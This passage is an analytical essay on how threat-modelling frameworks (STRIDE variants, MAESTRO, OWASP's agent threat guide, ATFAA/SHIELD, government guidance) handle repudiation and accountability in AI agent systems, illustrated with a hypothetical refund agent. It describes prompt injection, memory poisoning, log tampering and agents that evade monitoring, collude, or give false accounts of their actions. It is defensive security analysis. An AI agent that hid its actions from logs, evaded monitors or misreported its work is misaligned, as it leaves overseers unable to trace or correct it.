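Studies of STRIDE's accuracy give some idea of how ordinary teams handle the repudiation category. The results below predate the current interest in agents. Scandariato and colleagues ran the first such study over three years of a university course, in which 57 master's students worked in teams to analyse a digital publishing system for newspapers. The system had no security controls in the first two years. In the third year, the teams added authentication and authorisation themselves before analysing it.

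Precision is the share of a team's reported threats that are correct, and recall is the share of existing threats that the team reports.

| | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Students and teams | 41 in 10 teams | 16 in 4 teams |
| Average diagram size | 14.3 elements | 47.25 elements |
| Average time per team | 25.1 hours | 73.75 hours |
| Correct threats per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Precision | 0.81 | 0.76 |
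| Recall | 0.36 | 0.31 |

On average, the student teams were right about most of the threats they reported but missed about two thirds of the total. Results varied widely. In the first two years, one team found 53 of 55 applicable threats and another found 8 of 60. The students did not find the method difficult and seemed unaware of how much they had missed.

The students had particular trouble with repudiation, where they reported about as many incorrect threats as correct ones. In each of the other five categories, correct threats outnumbered incorrect ones. Many of the incorrect repudiation threats were too vague to assess and described no realistic course of events, which Scandariato and colleagues took as a sign that the students did not understand the category. Others came from misreading the assumptions. The students were told to assume that the system did no logging, which ruled out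 some of the log-related threats in the threat trees, but some teams reported them anyway.

The recall figure measures the share of applicable items in the published threat trees for which a team gave an example, not the share of all real threats that STRIDE reveals. The researchers counted a threat as correct only if it clearly corresponded to an item in a tree, so a team that found a real threat that was not in the trees would have lost precision and gained no recall. For a system of agents, this kind of scoring would penalise an analyst who reads "repudiation" broadly.

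The study also had no second method to compare STRIDE with, so it is not a controlled experiment, and Scandariato and colleagues call it descriptive. They do report one encouraging change in the four third-year teams. Before using STRIDE, the teams assumed that users would log in somehow. Afterwards, they wrote detailed requirements for authentication, and some called for auditing to deter people from getting around the access rules.

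A later industrial case study, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, which concentrates on the critical parts of a system. The STRIDE team documented 27 threats and the eSTRIDE team 13. Reviewers set aside 15 of the STRIDE threats because their descriptions lacked an attack scenario or a vulnerability. They judged the remaining 12 and all 13 eSTRIDE threats correct, which gives both methods a precision of 1. Counting the 15 incomplete threats as failures would lower STRIDE's precision to 0.44. Like the students with repudiation, these professionals recorded some threats in too little detail to act on.

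Other researchers compared STRIDE-per-element with STRIDE-per-interaction, the variant that would directly examine the handover between agents. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated an earlier experiment with different participants, partly to learn whether non-experts can use STRIDE in practice. According to the summary in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024), the per-interaction teams did better, but the differences in productivity and precision were not statistically significant. The 2024 paper's own experiment covers a later stage, in which people receive a finished diagram and judge whether proposed threats are valid.

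These experiments give little reason to prefer one variant over the other for conventional software. They don't settle which is better for agents, since analysts could find the same number of correct threats with each variant even if only one led them to examine the handover.

### Categories added for agents

If people struggle with the word, one remedy is to add a better one. Novack, a product manager at the security vendor Aiceberg, proposes two. Novack (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, calls the result STRIDE+LM. (Elsewhere in security, the LM in "STRIDE-LM" stands for lateral movement, an intruder's progress from one machine to the next. The two extensions have nothing else in common.)

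Novack's first new category, "Lack of Accountability", covers actions without clear governance or ownership, which make it hard to determine who is responsible when something goes wrong. The second, "Misunderstanding", covers undesirable assessments that a model makes because it lacks context or because someone has interfered with it.

In the refund example, the first category leads the analyst to ask who owns the refund agent, a question that a literal reading of repudiation doesn't raise. Asking it points the analyst to the manager who set the approval limit and the vendor who built the tool, even if there is no attacker and nobody denies an action. But the shop could answer the question by entering a manager's name in a register, without changing the log. The category's definition covers ownership and governance, but it doesn't specify what evidence the system must keep or which elements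 of the diagram the analyst should examine.

The "misunderstanding" category would cover the confusion between orders 4417 and 4471. But it describes a cause of harm, so an analyst could respond by giving the model better context without considering whether anyone could reconstruct the mistake later.

Novack bases his case for the extension on a comparison of STRIDE with two OWASP lists, one for language model applications and one for agents. He assigns 7 of their 25 threats to the new categories. That figure depends on how strictly one reads the original six categories, and an analyst who read them as flexibly as Ramil and colleagues might place some of the seven there. Novack also lists remedies for threats that he thinks need entirely new controls, including prompt injection, tool misuse and misaligned behaviour, but not OWASP's "Repudiation and Untraceability". He does argue at some length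 for explainable AI, meaning systems that let people trace a decision back to its data, context and logic, and warns that a language model's own account of its reasoning varies from run to run and is hard to audit.

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025), the other extension aimed at agents, is more technical. It adds an A for attacks specific to AI agents, which covers prompt injection, false material planted in the agent's context or memory, unsafe use of tools, and interference with the model's reasoning. All of these are ways to make an agent misbehave. The category would usefully draw an analyst's attention to the hidden line in the complaint, and she might respond by filtering the text of complaints. But it wouldn't prompt her to check whether the shop could prove afterwards that the hidden line was the cause. That task still falls under R, for repudiation, whose definition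 hasn't changed.

ASTRIDE also automates the analysis. Several models that can read images list threats from a diagram of the system, and a separate language model merges their lists into one report giving each threat's category, component, description and remedy. Automation would save time, but it makes the analysis depend even more on the diagram, because the models have only the diagram and its accompanying description, whereas a human analyst can also ask a developer how the planning agent picks an order.

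Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on five-sixths of about 1,200 synthetic examples and kept the rest for testing. Their evaluation consists of training curves and sample outputs. The curves show larger errors on new examples than on the training data, which they take as a sign that the models had learned the training data too closely. In one sample, a model found only one threat, a prompt injection, before training. After training, it also found planted context and unsafe tool use, and suggested remedies. A second model's remedies after training included "justification trails" for the agent's reasoning and a record of where items in its memory came from. Either would help an investigator, although ASTRIDE includes them to prevent attacks. Bandara and colleagues claim that the platform is accurate, but they report neither precision nor recall, so readers cannot compare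 its accuracy with that of the students who analysed the newspaper system.

STRIDE-AI is older, presented by Mauri and Damiani in 2021. Bandara and colleagues describe it as a way to find threats to the assets behind a machine learning model, such as its datasets and training environment. These assets matter for accountability when a failure originates in training. If someone had corrupted the data used to train the refund model to match complaints to orders, an analysis of the shop's running system might never discover it. But training data does not record who authorised a particular refund, so a threat model of these assets would not expose the break between the sub-agent and Dana. Bandara and colleagues compare STRIDE-AI and six other approaches with their own platform by software features, such as whether each can read diagrams, not by the threats each one finds.

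Researchers could test whether a new category helps by giving two groups of analysts the same diagram of an agent system. One group would use the original six categories, the other would use those six plus the new one, and the researchers would count the accountability threats each group found. Neither Novack nor Bandara and colleagues report such a test. To be fair to both groups, the researchers would have to base the answer key on actual disputes about agents, because a key based on the existing threat trees would count some of the best answers as wrong.

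## MAESTRO: threats sorted by layer of the agent system

MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) sorts threats by where they arise in an agent system, with a separate list for each part. Novack's approach and ASTRIDE, by contrast, keep STRIDE's six categories and add to them. Huang (2025) presented MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, posted that February on the website of the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance.

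### Seven layers and six steps

MAESTRO combines a reference architecture, a threat catalogue and a method. The architecture has seven layers, shown here with the parts of the refund example that would fall into each.

| Layer | Refund example | One of the listed threats |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model that receives Dana's sentence | Inputs crafted to fool the model |
| 2. Data operations | Orders, complaints, the agent's memory | Tampering with stored data |
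| 3. Agent frameworks | The code that turns the model's output into tool calls | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The shop's servers | An intruder moving between machines |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | The log | False monitoring data |
| 6. Security and compliance | The credential, the approval rule | Security agents that nobody can explain |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Dana, the customer, the payment company | Repudiation |

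Layer 6 applies to all the other layers. The sub-agent could belong in layer 3, as part of the software that runs the agents, or in layer 7, as another agent that the first one interacts with.

The analyst first sorts the system's components into the layers and notes each agent's abilities, goals and interactions. She then goes through each layer's list of threats and adapts them to her system. Third, she looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the container where an agent runs (layer 4) and plants false data in its data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans controls, and finally puts them in place and updates the threat model as the system changes.

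### Accountability in three places

Repudiation is one of thirteen threats in layer 7. Huang describes it as "AI agents denying actions they performed", which causes accountability problems because actions are hard to trace back to an agent. Related threats include attacks on monitoring in layer 5, such as false data that hides an incident from the security team, and a lack of explainability in layer 6, which makes it hard to audit actions or find the root cause of a failure.

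Nobody has interfered with the shop's original log, but it lacks the approval, the card and Dana's name. None of the six threats in layer 5 covers these omissions. They concern people who interfere with monitoring or evaluation, agents that evade it, and logs that leak sensitive data. The explainability entry in layer 6 applies only to AI agents that work as security tools, so it doesn't cover the support agent's choice between orders 4417 and 4471.

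Sorting threats by layer can help a large company, where one team may run the logs, another may issue credentials and a third may deal with outside partners, because each would find its part of the accountability problem in its own layer. But Dana's authority starts in layer 7, passes through the agent software in layer 3 and ends up behind a credential in layer 6, while the evidence of that path belongs in layer 5. Each team could address every threat on its own list without noticing that her name is lost between layers.

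An analyst would most naturally catch a loss of authority or evidence when searching for cross-layer threats. Huang lists five kinds: supply chain attacks, intruders moving between layers, privilege escalation, data leakage, and misaligned goals that spread from one agent to others. None of these is a loss of authority or evidence, so the analyst would have to think of that herself.

Working layer by layer can even weaken the evidence. A team might remove card numbers from logs to prevent data leakage, but the logs would then no longer show whether the shop's card rule was followed. Huang lists no control specifically against repudiation that might offset this loss. He recommends explainable AI to aid auditing, but he recommends "strong audit trails" only for systems where people work alongside agents, to protect against manipulated human feedback.

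### Who has a reason to deny

A model can produce a false account of what it did, which would mislead a shop that relied on it. But only people and companies have a reason to deny something. Dana might deny asking for the refund, and the shop might deny authorising its agent to pay that card. The vendor might deny that its tool swapped two digits of the order number, and the customer might deny receiving the money.

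Huang's wording makes more sense if another company runs the agent. He describes layer 7 as a marketplace, where a shop could hire such an agent, and "the agent denies it" would then mean that the company denies it. But the shop's log already traces the refund to support-agent-2, so an analyst who read Huang's entry literally could mark the threat as solved.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by agents, describes such threats more precisely. It tags them with MAESTRO's layers but defines each by its actor, the surface the actor works on, the capability used and the goal. In the refund example, an analyst might define the repudiation threat as the tool vendor (actor) using its permission to edit (capability) the transaction log (surface) to avoid liability (goal). An analyst who named the agent as the actor would struggle to identify a goal.

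### The case against STRIDE

Huang argues that STRIDE is too narrow to cover attacks specific to machine learning, such as poisoned training data. He adds that it is poorly suited to modelling autonomous behaviour that changes over time and does not explicitly cover interactions between agents. He does not mention repudiation in these criticisms.

The complaint about machine learning is largely about vocabulary, because altering training data without permission is already tampering under STRIDE, though a beginner might not think of it. The other two complaints bear more on accountability. Changing behaviour includes the creation of sub-agents after the analyst has drawn the diagram, and interaction between agents includes the handover that the STRIDE table doesn't mark for repudiation. MAESTRO handles new sub-agents better than STRIDE because each one belongs to an existing layer, which already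 has a list of threats. But Huang is concerned with other dangers. His examples of harmful interaction are agents that collude to manipulate prices and agents that exploit one another's weaknesses.

He comes closest to the accountability problem in a list of gaps he sees in existing frameworks generally. Under "Explainability and Auditability", he writes that opaque AI makes it hard to find the root cause of an incident or to audit an agent for compliance. This applies to any agent, including Dana's. But MAESTRO's layers address this problem only in the entry on security agents, so the framework only partly fills the gap he identified.

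### A playbook with better questions

A later playbook puts repudiation in a different layer and handles it better. Its first version came out on 13 February 2026, with ten phases of analysis, OWASP's first fifteen agent threats and further threats of its own (*Changelog*, 2026). Its *MAESTRO Layers* page assigns OWASP's "Repudiation & Untraceability" to layer 5, with the logs, and lists questions for the analyst as well as threats. The layer 5 questions include whether anyone can trace an agent's decisions from end to end, and whether the system keeps audit logs that nobody can change. One layer 6 question is whether authorisation carries through the agent from end to end.

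Dana's shop would answer no to all three questions. The credential belongs to support-agent-2, the log omits both the plan and the handover, and an administrator can edit the log. The questions expose most of the gaps without requiring anyone to imagine a lying agent. But they are so broad that a team might add Dana's name to each entry, conclude that it can now trace decisions from end to end, and never notice the missing approval.

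The playbook's *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* also includes a phase in which the analyst follows critical assets through the system. The phase mainly covers sensitive data, but she could treat Dana's authority as an asset too. She would then have to mark where it enters, where it is passed on and where the record of it stops.

### A network monitor and a protocol for agents

Several groups have applied MAESTRO to actual designs. Zambare, Thanikella and Liu (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI*, built an agent that monitors a computer network, flags unusual traffic and adjusts some of its own settings. They listed ten threats, none of which is repudiation. They rated each threat from 1 to 3 on its likelihood, its impact and how easily an adversary could carry it out, then multiplied the three ratings. Resource exhaustion received the maximum score of 27.

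Accountability threats would score low under this formula. The mix-up between orders 4417 and 4471 involves no adversary, so E would presumably be 1, and even a frequent and very costly mix-up could score at most 9. Huang's own ranking step uses only likelihood and impact, so it doesn't have this bias.

Zambare and colleagues also had trouble assigning threats to layers. Their two threat tables give different primary layers for four of the ten threats. Supply chain compromise, for instance, is in layer 6 in one table and layer 2 in the other. *Beyond the Mandate* sets out explicit rules for assigning layers, such as using layer 1 only when a threat depends on the model's behaviour. Without shared rules, two teams could file the same repudiation threat under different layers, and a reader comparing their reports layer by layer might think one team had missed it.

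They then tried two of the attacks. In the first, they replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The agent's dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, and the interval grew under attack. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the delay, which is about 13 seconds in some passages and about thirteen times the normal interval in another.

In the second test, Zambare and colleagues added 20 false reports of severe attacks to the agent's history file. The agent responded by recording network traffic for longer than usual, which produced a huge file and slowed detection. The false reports also undermined accountability, because anyone who later asked why the agent had recorded so much would find 20 entries that appeared to justify it. The researchers acknowledge that such agents can do little to establish where their data came from, but they measured only the loss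 of performance. Their remedies include tamper-proof storage of inputs, intermediate reasoning, tool calls and outputs. This would preserve much of the evidence an auditor needs, although none of the threats they list is a reason to collect it for a dispute.

Habler, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging Google's A2A Protocol*, found more accountability threats in A2A, a protocol that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks. An agent publishes a description of its abilities and login requirements, and another agent reads it, authenticates and sends a task with a unique identifier. One of the ten threats in the analysis is a privileged user or agent who manipulates a task's status or disables logging to conceal unauthorised actions. Unlike Huang's original entry, this one includes a person with a motive. The remedies include audit logs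 with integrity checks, and separation of duties so that the same person can't both act and control the record.

The paper also works through two hypothetical deployments, one for editing documents and one for analysing data. It adds log tampering, log forgery and insufficient auditing of task changes to the threats in layer 5. It then traces a threat across layers, in which poor logging of those changes lets attacks go undetected in the wider ecosystem of agents. MAESTRO's third step can therefore help analysts notice missing evidence, at least when they know the protocol well.

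They worry mainly about attacks that nobody notices, but settling a dispute takes more evidence than raising an alarm. In the refund example, a task identifier would link the sub-agent's records to the agent's, but it would not lead back to Dana. Keita and Homan's tree of agents has the same gap. None of the ten threats covers a task that can no longer be traced to the person who requested it.

### TITO and the search for a comparison

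TITO ("Threat In and Threat Out") is a tool that scans an agent's source code for threats. *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (Leath and Huang, 2026) describes a scan of an agent that could run commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, the tool found 24 assets, 169 data flows between them and 9 threats.

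The paper's most serious finding was an exposed API key, which it notes any scanner would catch. It describes as more interesting the finding that user input went straight to the model, and the model's output went straight to the tools without a permission check. A prompt injection could therefore give an attacker the equivalent of a login on the machine, and because the agent stored its conversations, the injected text could keep influencing it later.

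TITO concentrates on layers 1 to 3, whose contents are easiest to see in source code. It therefore leaves out the logs in layer 5, the compliance controls in layer 6 and the repudiation entry in layer 7. A clean TITO report would not show whether the shop could prove who ordered a refund. Leath and Huang say that covering the remaining layers will require information from running systems and their configuration.

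When a developer proposes a change, TITO can report only the threats that the change introduces, and can block the change if they are serious enough. A similar check could help with accountability by stopping a developer from adding a refund tool that writes no log entry, or from removing the field that holds the approval.

Leath and Huang claim that MAESTRO reveals threats that STRIDE alone cannot. They report that the tool, which originally used an extended version of STRIDE, missed the risks specific to agents until they added MAESTRO's layers. But they give no results for the same code with and without MAESTRO. The scan they describe also used a separate feature that connects individual findings into attack paths, and that feature, more than the layers, may have revealed the route from user input to the tools.

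*Taking Maestro in Stride*, by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, comes nearest to comparing the two methods. It applies STRIDE to a simple agent that looks up travel data, and MAESTRO to a more capable version that books flights. The STRIDE analysis includes a specific repudiation threat, in which the agent or an employee denies having accessed the data or communicated with the other. The MAESTRO analysis only lists repudiation among the common threats for layer 7, with no scenario or control. Because the two analyses cover different systems, they don't establish which method is better at finding repudiation, but they do illustrate how easily it can be overlooked in a long list.

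The MAESTRO analysis covers mistakes that involve no attacker, such as booking a flight for the wrong employee or to the wrong San Jose. It proposes requiring clearer input, such as an employee number. This would prevent some errors but would not help anyone explain the rest.

In a third version of the system, the agent can write to the approvals database. Bishop Fox classifies this as excessive permissions in layer 4 of MAESTRO and as tampering under STRIDE. This access also weakens the approvals as evidence, because an approval proves little if the agent could have entered it itself. The article recommends using both methods, which seems sensible here, though neither label leads directly to this problem of evidence.

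### Version 2

By late 2025, Huang was relying on a framework other than MAESTRO for accountability. *AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform for supervising agents, designed around the four functions of a voluntary American risk management framework: govern, map, measure and manage. It uses MAESTRO to map risks and puts accountability under governance. An optional governance component copies agent registrations, policy changes and serious incidents to a public ledger, but an ordinary refund would not appear there. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* makes a similar division, using MAESTRO to identify what could go wrong and a separate framework to keep control.

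This division makes sense for assigning work but is risky for threat modelling, because a team that leaves accountability to governance may never ask what it could not prove if a record were missing.

Version 2 brings governance into MAESTRO's structure. The Cloud Security Alliance's *MAESTRO v2* (2026), released on 22 June 2026, expands the seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. Governance, safety, monitoring and identity management become cross-cutting layers under a central "Trust Control Plane". The domains match those of a reference architecture that the Alliance released on the same day, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Agents* (2026):

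- Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge (layers 1–3)
- Agency, Environment, and Execution (layers 4–7)
- Governance and Accountability (layers 8–10)

Version 2 makes accountability part of the model's structure, whereas version 1 had only scattered threats. If the new layers bring together identity, monitoring and policy, an analyst could follow Dana's authority and the evidence for it in one part of the model. The Alliance's summaries of the two documents don't mention repudiation, so it is unclear from them whether version 2 still describes it as agents denying their actions, and whether the threat has moved out of the agent ecosystem layer. The Alliance still labelled version 2 as open for peer review in September 2026, so its treatment of repudiation could change.

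## Threat catalogues and risk scores

An analyst who has no time for STRIDE's table or MAESTRO's layers can check her design against a threat catalogue instead. For each entry, she asks whether the threat could occur in her system, writes down how, and chooses from the listed remedies. This is quick, and it lets her draw on threats that others have already described, such as memory poisoning (planting false information where an agent will later recall it). But her analysis depends on how the catalogue words its entries, and the catalogue may have only one entry on accountability.

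### OWASP's entry on missing traces

OWASP's guide to agent threats, now in version 1.1 (December 2025), numbers its entries from T1 to T17. Readers answer six yes-or-no questions to find out which entries apply.

| Question | Threats to check if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent work out its own steps? | Manipulated goals, misaligned behaviour, repudiation and untraceability (T8) |
| Does it rely on stored memory? | Memory poisoning, false information that spreads |
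| Does it act through tools or other systems? | Tool misuse, excessive privileges, overload, malicious code, protocol abuse, supply chain attacks |
| Does the system rely on authentication? | Identity spoofing |
| Does it need people in order to work? | Overwhelmed reviewers, manipulated users |
| Do several agents interact? | Poisoned messages, attacks on delegation, rogue agents |

An AI agent by definition chooses its own steps, so everyone who follows this path has to read T8. Dana's shop would answer yes to all six questions, so it would have to read all seventeen entries.

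The last question is less helpful. OWASP warns that actions are harder to trace when several agents work in parallel, but the three entries under that question concern attackers and compromised agents. An analyst who considers the sub-agent at this point will look for an intruder in the handover, but the handover drops Dana's name even when there is no intruder.

T8 has "repudiation" in its title but doesn't require anyone to deny an action. OWASP has kept the idea of an untraceable action from Kohnfelder and Garg's original category but mostly dropped the category's other idea, that of a deniable action.

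T8 makes the sub-agent much easier to analyse because the analyst no longer has to imagine it having a reason to lie, as she did under STRIDE. She only has to ask whether anyone could trace its payment and reconstruct why it chose order 4417. The same question covers the mix-up with order 4471, in which everyone is honest.

But a denial also involves someone who disputes the action and someone who has to be convinced, and T8 includes neither. An analyst who asks only whether a trace exists may accept a log that the shop can read but the bank has no reason to believe. She may also fail to notice that a trace leads to the wrong person. In the hijacked refund, the repaired log leads to Dana, who never asked for money to go to a stranger. OWASP describes a similar case, in which an attacker acts under another user's identity and leaves that user liable, but classifies it as identity spoofing.

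Three scenarios illustrate T8:

- An attacker manipulates the records of a financial system so that unauthorised transactions are missing or incomplete.
- An attacker provokes a security agent into actions that leave little or no trace in the log.
- An agent in a regulated industry produces incomplete audit trails because the logging keeps failing, and nobody can verify whether its decisions complied with the rules.

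The third scenario fits the shop best, because no one can tell from the shop's log whether a supervisor approved the refund. It is also the only one of the three without an attacker. OWASP applies T8 again in three worked threat models, all involving attackers: an office assistant, a home security system and an agent that processes expense claims. In the last, someone uses prompt injection to make a logging agent delete fraudulent transactions. None of the six cases covers a log that is complete but doesn't show on whose authority an agent acted.

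### Remedies in several places

For T8, OWASP recommends comprehensive logging, cryptographic verification, "enriched metadata" and real-time monitoring. Its playbook for T8, which also covers the entries on manipulated goals and misaligned behaviour, specifies audit trails that nobody can alter, a record of every human override of the agent, and an alert when a high-risk action is denied and later approved under suspicious conditions.

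That alert would help Dana's shop more than its wording suggests, because to detect such reversals the shop would have to start recording the blocked first attempt and the supervisor's approval, neither of which it logs now.

The T8 remedies do not require the log to name the principal or contain her request. "Enriched metadata" could include both, or only a server name and a software version.

OWASP lists other useful controls under different threats. It recommends logging all communication between agents to defend against protocol abuse (T16), and tracking the source of each memory update to defend against memory poisoning. In its playbook on tools, it also recommends logging every tool interaction in enough detail for an investigation. A team that applied only the controls under T8 could have an unalterable log that omits the handover to the sub-agent.

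OWASP's shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, has no heading for repudiation or untraceability. Teams must consider the problem under broader headings, such as identity and privilege abuse or the exploitation of people's trust in agents. A team that uses only this list won't have a specific entry reminding it to examine the log.

### Catalogues built around attackers

*Securing Agentic AI: A Comprehensive Threat Model and Mitigation Framework for Generative AI Agents* (Narajala and Narayan, 2025) describes nine threats in five domains. The paper calls this catalogue ATFAA (Advanced Threat Framework for Autonomous AI Agents) and pairs it with six defensive strategies called SHIELD.

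The governance circumvention domain contains two threats. In the first, an attacker floods reviewers and monitoring systems with trivial events until they miss a serious one. In the second, "Governance Evasion and Obfuscation", an attacker hides who was responsible. The attacker might spread an attack across several agents, use short-lived identities, or exploit interactions that the system logs poorly. This second threat is the only one of the nine that Narajala and Narayan classify as repudiation.

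The entry is more specific than T8 and points the analyst to the gaps between agents. At Dana's shop, an attacker might get one agent to change a customer's stored card and another to send a refund to that card. Each agent's log could look normal, and only a record connecting the two actions would reveal the attack.

However, the entry also covers attacks that stay below detection thresholds, which is a different problem. The shop might notice within an hour that 86 euros had gone to the wrong card and still never learn why. A team could improve its alarms and think it had dealt with the entry. The entry is also defined in terms of an attacker, so it doesn't fit the mix-up between orders 4417 and 4471, or a log format without a field for approvals.

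The main SHIELD control for this threat is "Logging Immutability". Despite the name, it also covers what the log should contain: the agent's inputs, its tool calls with their parameters, the outputs, information about identity and attribution, and reasoning traces where feasible. This is considerably more useful than "comprehensive logging", because a shop that followed it would keep the complaint, the values sent to the payment company and perhaps the plan. (Whether signing and write-once storage make such a log trustworthy is a separate matter.)

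Narajala and Narayan also want to keep sensitive content and personal data out of the log, which would again leave the shop without the evidence for its card rule. They then recommend protecting each log as strictly as the most sensitive data its agent can access, which makes sense only if some of that data may end up in the log. They do not explain how to reconcile the two instructions.

They also discuss delayed effects. False information in an agent's memory may influence its actions only weeks or months later, which makes the original cause very hard to find. If the shop deletes its logs after 30 days, and a message from two months ago taught the agent a false refund policy, the shop would have a complete record of the wrong refund but no record of the message that caused it.

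Narajala and Narayan based the catalogue on published research, theoretical analysis and case studies, and asked a panel of seven researchers and practitioners to review it. They acknowledge that the work is mainly theoretical and that they did not test the threats extensively against live systems.

MITRE ATLAS, the knowledge base of attacks on AI systems, is even more closely tied to attackers. It lists adversaries' tactics (their goals at each stage of an attack) and techniques (how they pursue those goals). Narajala and Narayan criticise it for concentrating on attacks against machine learning models and giving too little attention to agents. For accountability, the larger obstacle is that its structure covers only what adversaries do. An attacker who hides an instruction in a complaint fits that structure, but a planning agent that picks the first complaint from an unranked list does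 not, nor does a developer who forgets the approval field.

An analyst can still use ATLAS to look for gaps in her records. For each technique that could work against her system, she can ask what trace it would leave and whether an investigator could tell it from normal use. For prompt injection, the trace would be in the text of the complaint, which the shop does not keep. She won't find gaps this way if they matter only when nobody attacks.

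Microsoft's Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems starts from what goes wrong, so it can include failures without an attacker. It separates security failures from safety failures and lists insufficient transparency and accountability as a safety failure. That category reasonably covers the mix-up between the two orders. But if a company's security team does the threat modelling and another team handles safety, each might leave the shop's log to the other.

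### Accountability as a risk group of its own

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give accountability more space. They make it one of five groups of agent risks, alongside privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, and structure. Their discussion of accountability begins with how an agent system can obscure the cause of an action, whether or not anyone meant harm.

The agencies give the example of an incorrect payment approval that nobody can trace to a single agent. They say the organisation then has difficulty explaining the outcome, assigning responsibility and demonstrating compliance.

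Checking compliance, explaining an error and assigning responsibility need different evidence, so a team that treats them as one problem might solve the easiest and stop there. To check compliance, the shop could compare a payment's fields with its own rules. To explain why the wrong order was refunded, it would need the list of complaints that the retrieval agent returned, in the original sequence. To assign responsibility, it would also need to know what each agent was supposed to do with that list, which might be in a design document and not in any log.

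The agencies also note that long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context produce enormous logs. Much of this material is repetitive or loosely structured, so people struggle to extract anything meaningful from it. That is a fair objection to T8's "comprehensive logging". A short record that includes the card and the approval would help the shop's auditor more than a thousand pages of model output without them.

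Two other problems in this group get less attention elsewhere. An agent with access to tools may still answer from what its model learned in training, often with no sign of this in the output. If the agent writes that the lamp arrived broken, a reader can't tell whether it found this in the complaint or made a plausible guess. The agencies recommend that agents cite the sources of key parts of their responses. They also warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary, as the payment company's server does for the shop.

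As with OWASP's guide, some of the most relevant material is in unexpected places, outside the pages on accountability. The agencies recommend "recorded grant chains" when an agent delegates its authority, which the shop lacks between Dana and the sub-agent, but this recommendation is in a list about managing third-party components. The advice to give agents no write access to logs is under isolation, and the procurement attack, in which the logs look legitimate, is under privilege.

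The agencies advise developers to authenticate calls between agents and services with mutual transport layer security "to ensure non-repudiation", but the protocol does not provide this. Both ends of a connection prove who they are and then exchange encrypted messages. This protects the connection well, but both ends hold the keys that protect the messages, so either could have fabricated a saved copy of the conversation. The sub-agent could verify that it was talking to the payment company, but the customer's bank would have no proof of what they exchanged.

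If a team followed the agencies' advice to model threats with OWASP and MITRE ATLAS but did not also use the agencies' own accountability group, it would rely on one OWASP entry and a list of attackers' techniques.

### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, tried to measure how much such frameworks cover. They compiled a technical description of modern agent systems in 86 chapters, then had a generative model search each part for threats and explain why each one differed from the known threats to a single AI model. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed the resulting candidates, which numbered about 1,700. The final taxonomy has 193 main threats in nine categories. Nguyen et al. scored sixteen frameworks against every threat on a three-point scale.

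OWASP's work on agent security had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. It also ranked first for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office ranked first for development and operation. Among the other frameworks, ATFAA and SHIELD were the most specific about system architecture. The least covered categories were non-determinism, with an average score of 1.231 across all sixteen frameworks, and data leakage, with 1.340. Five threats were not covered by any framework.

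Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category, which is hard to square with 65.3%. The two statements would be compatible if the scale runs from 1 to 3 and the percentage is the average score divided by 3. OWASP's average would then be about 1.96, just short of the 2 that they expected as a minimum. A framework that covered nothing at all would still get 33.3%. Measured from the bottom of the scale to the top, OWASP's coverage would be

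(1.96 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.48, or 48%.

If this reading is right, even the leading framework addresses the threats only about half as fully as it could.

None of the nine categories is devoted to accountability. The closest is "Identity and Provenance", which was not among the two lowest. Its entries are often sharper than T8:

- Twenty agents share one database password. When somebody queries the salary data, the database log contains the shared credential, and an investigator can't tell whether the human resources assistant, the analyst or the payroll agent sent the query.
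- One plugin calls a second, which calls a third. The service at the end sees only the identity of the software that runs all three.
- A compromised agent makes a tool call under another agent's name, so the log implicates an agent that did nothing.

An analyst could turn any of these into a direct question about support-agent-2. The second is close to the shop's problem, because each handover removes part of the chain back to Dana.

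Even so, a high score in this category would be weak evidence that a framework helps with disputes. Many of the entries are about which agent should bear the cost of computing time, which is a different kind of attribution, and several threats to evidence are in other categories. In the category on the coupling of agents and tools, Nguyen and colleagues describe approval screens that show a harmless phrase such as "Update customer record" and hide the underlying database change. They also describe requests that go through automatically if no reviewer responds in time, which an attacker can exploit by submitting them on a Friday evening. Either would weaken the supervisor's approval as evidence, because an auditor could not assume that she had seen the card number or that she was at work when the request went through.

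Auditors can't rely on rerunning a non-deterministic agent, so they need records made at the time. The low coverage of non-determinism indirectly suggests that many frameworks pay little attention to this need.

The scores measure how far each document addresses the listed threats, not how many of those threats a team would find by using it. In the student experiments with STRIDE, teams handled repudiation badly even though it was one of the six categories. The taxonomy also deliberately excludes threats that are the same for a single model, although a log without an approval field is as much of a problem with one agent as with several.

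### Ratings that put accountability last

After listing the threats, a team has to decide which to deal with first. Narajala and Narayan rate each of their nine threats for likelihood, impact and difficulty of detection. They rate governance evasion as medium in likelihood, severe in impact and extreme in difficulty of detection. An extreme rating for detection means that the threat looks like normal operation unless specialised analysis is used.

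They don't combine the ratings into a number, but many teams would. Suppose a team gives 1 to 3 points for likelihood (low, medium, high) and 1 to 3 for impact (medium, severe, critical), then multiplies them. Governance evasion scores 2 × 2 = 4, which is eighth out of nine, ahead of only the attack that wastes computing resources, which scores 3. If the team also multiplies by 1 to 4 points for difficulty of detection, governance evasion rises to 16 and moves up one place.

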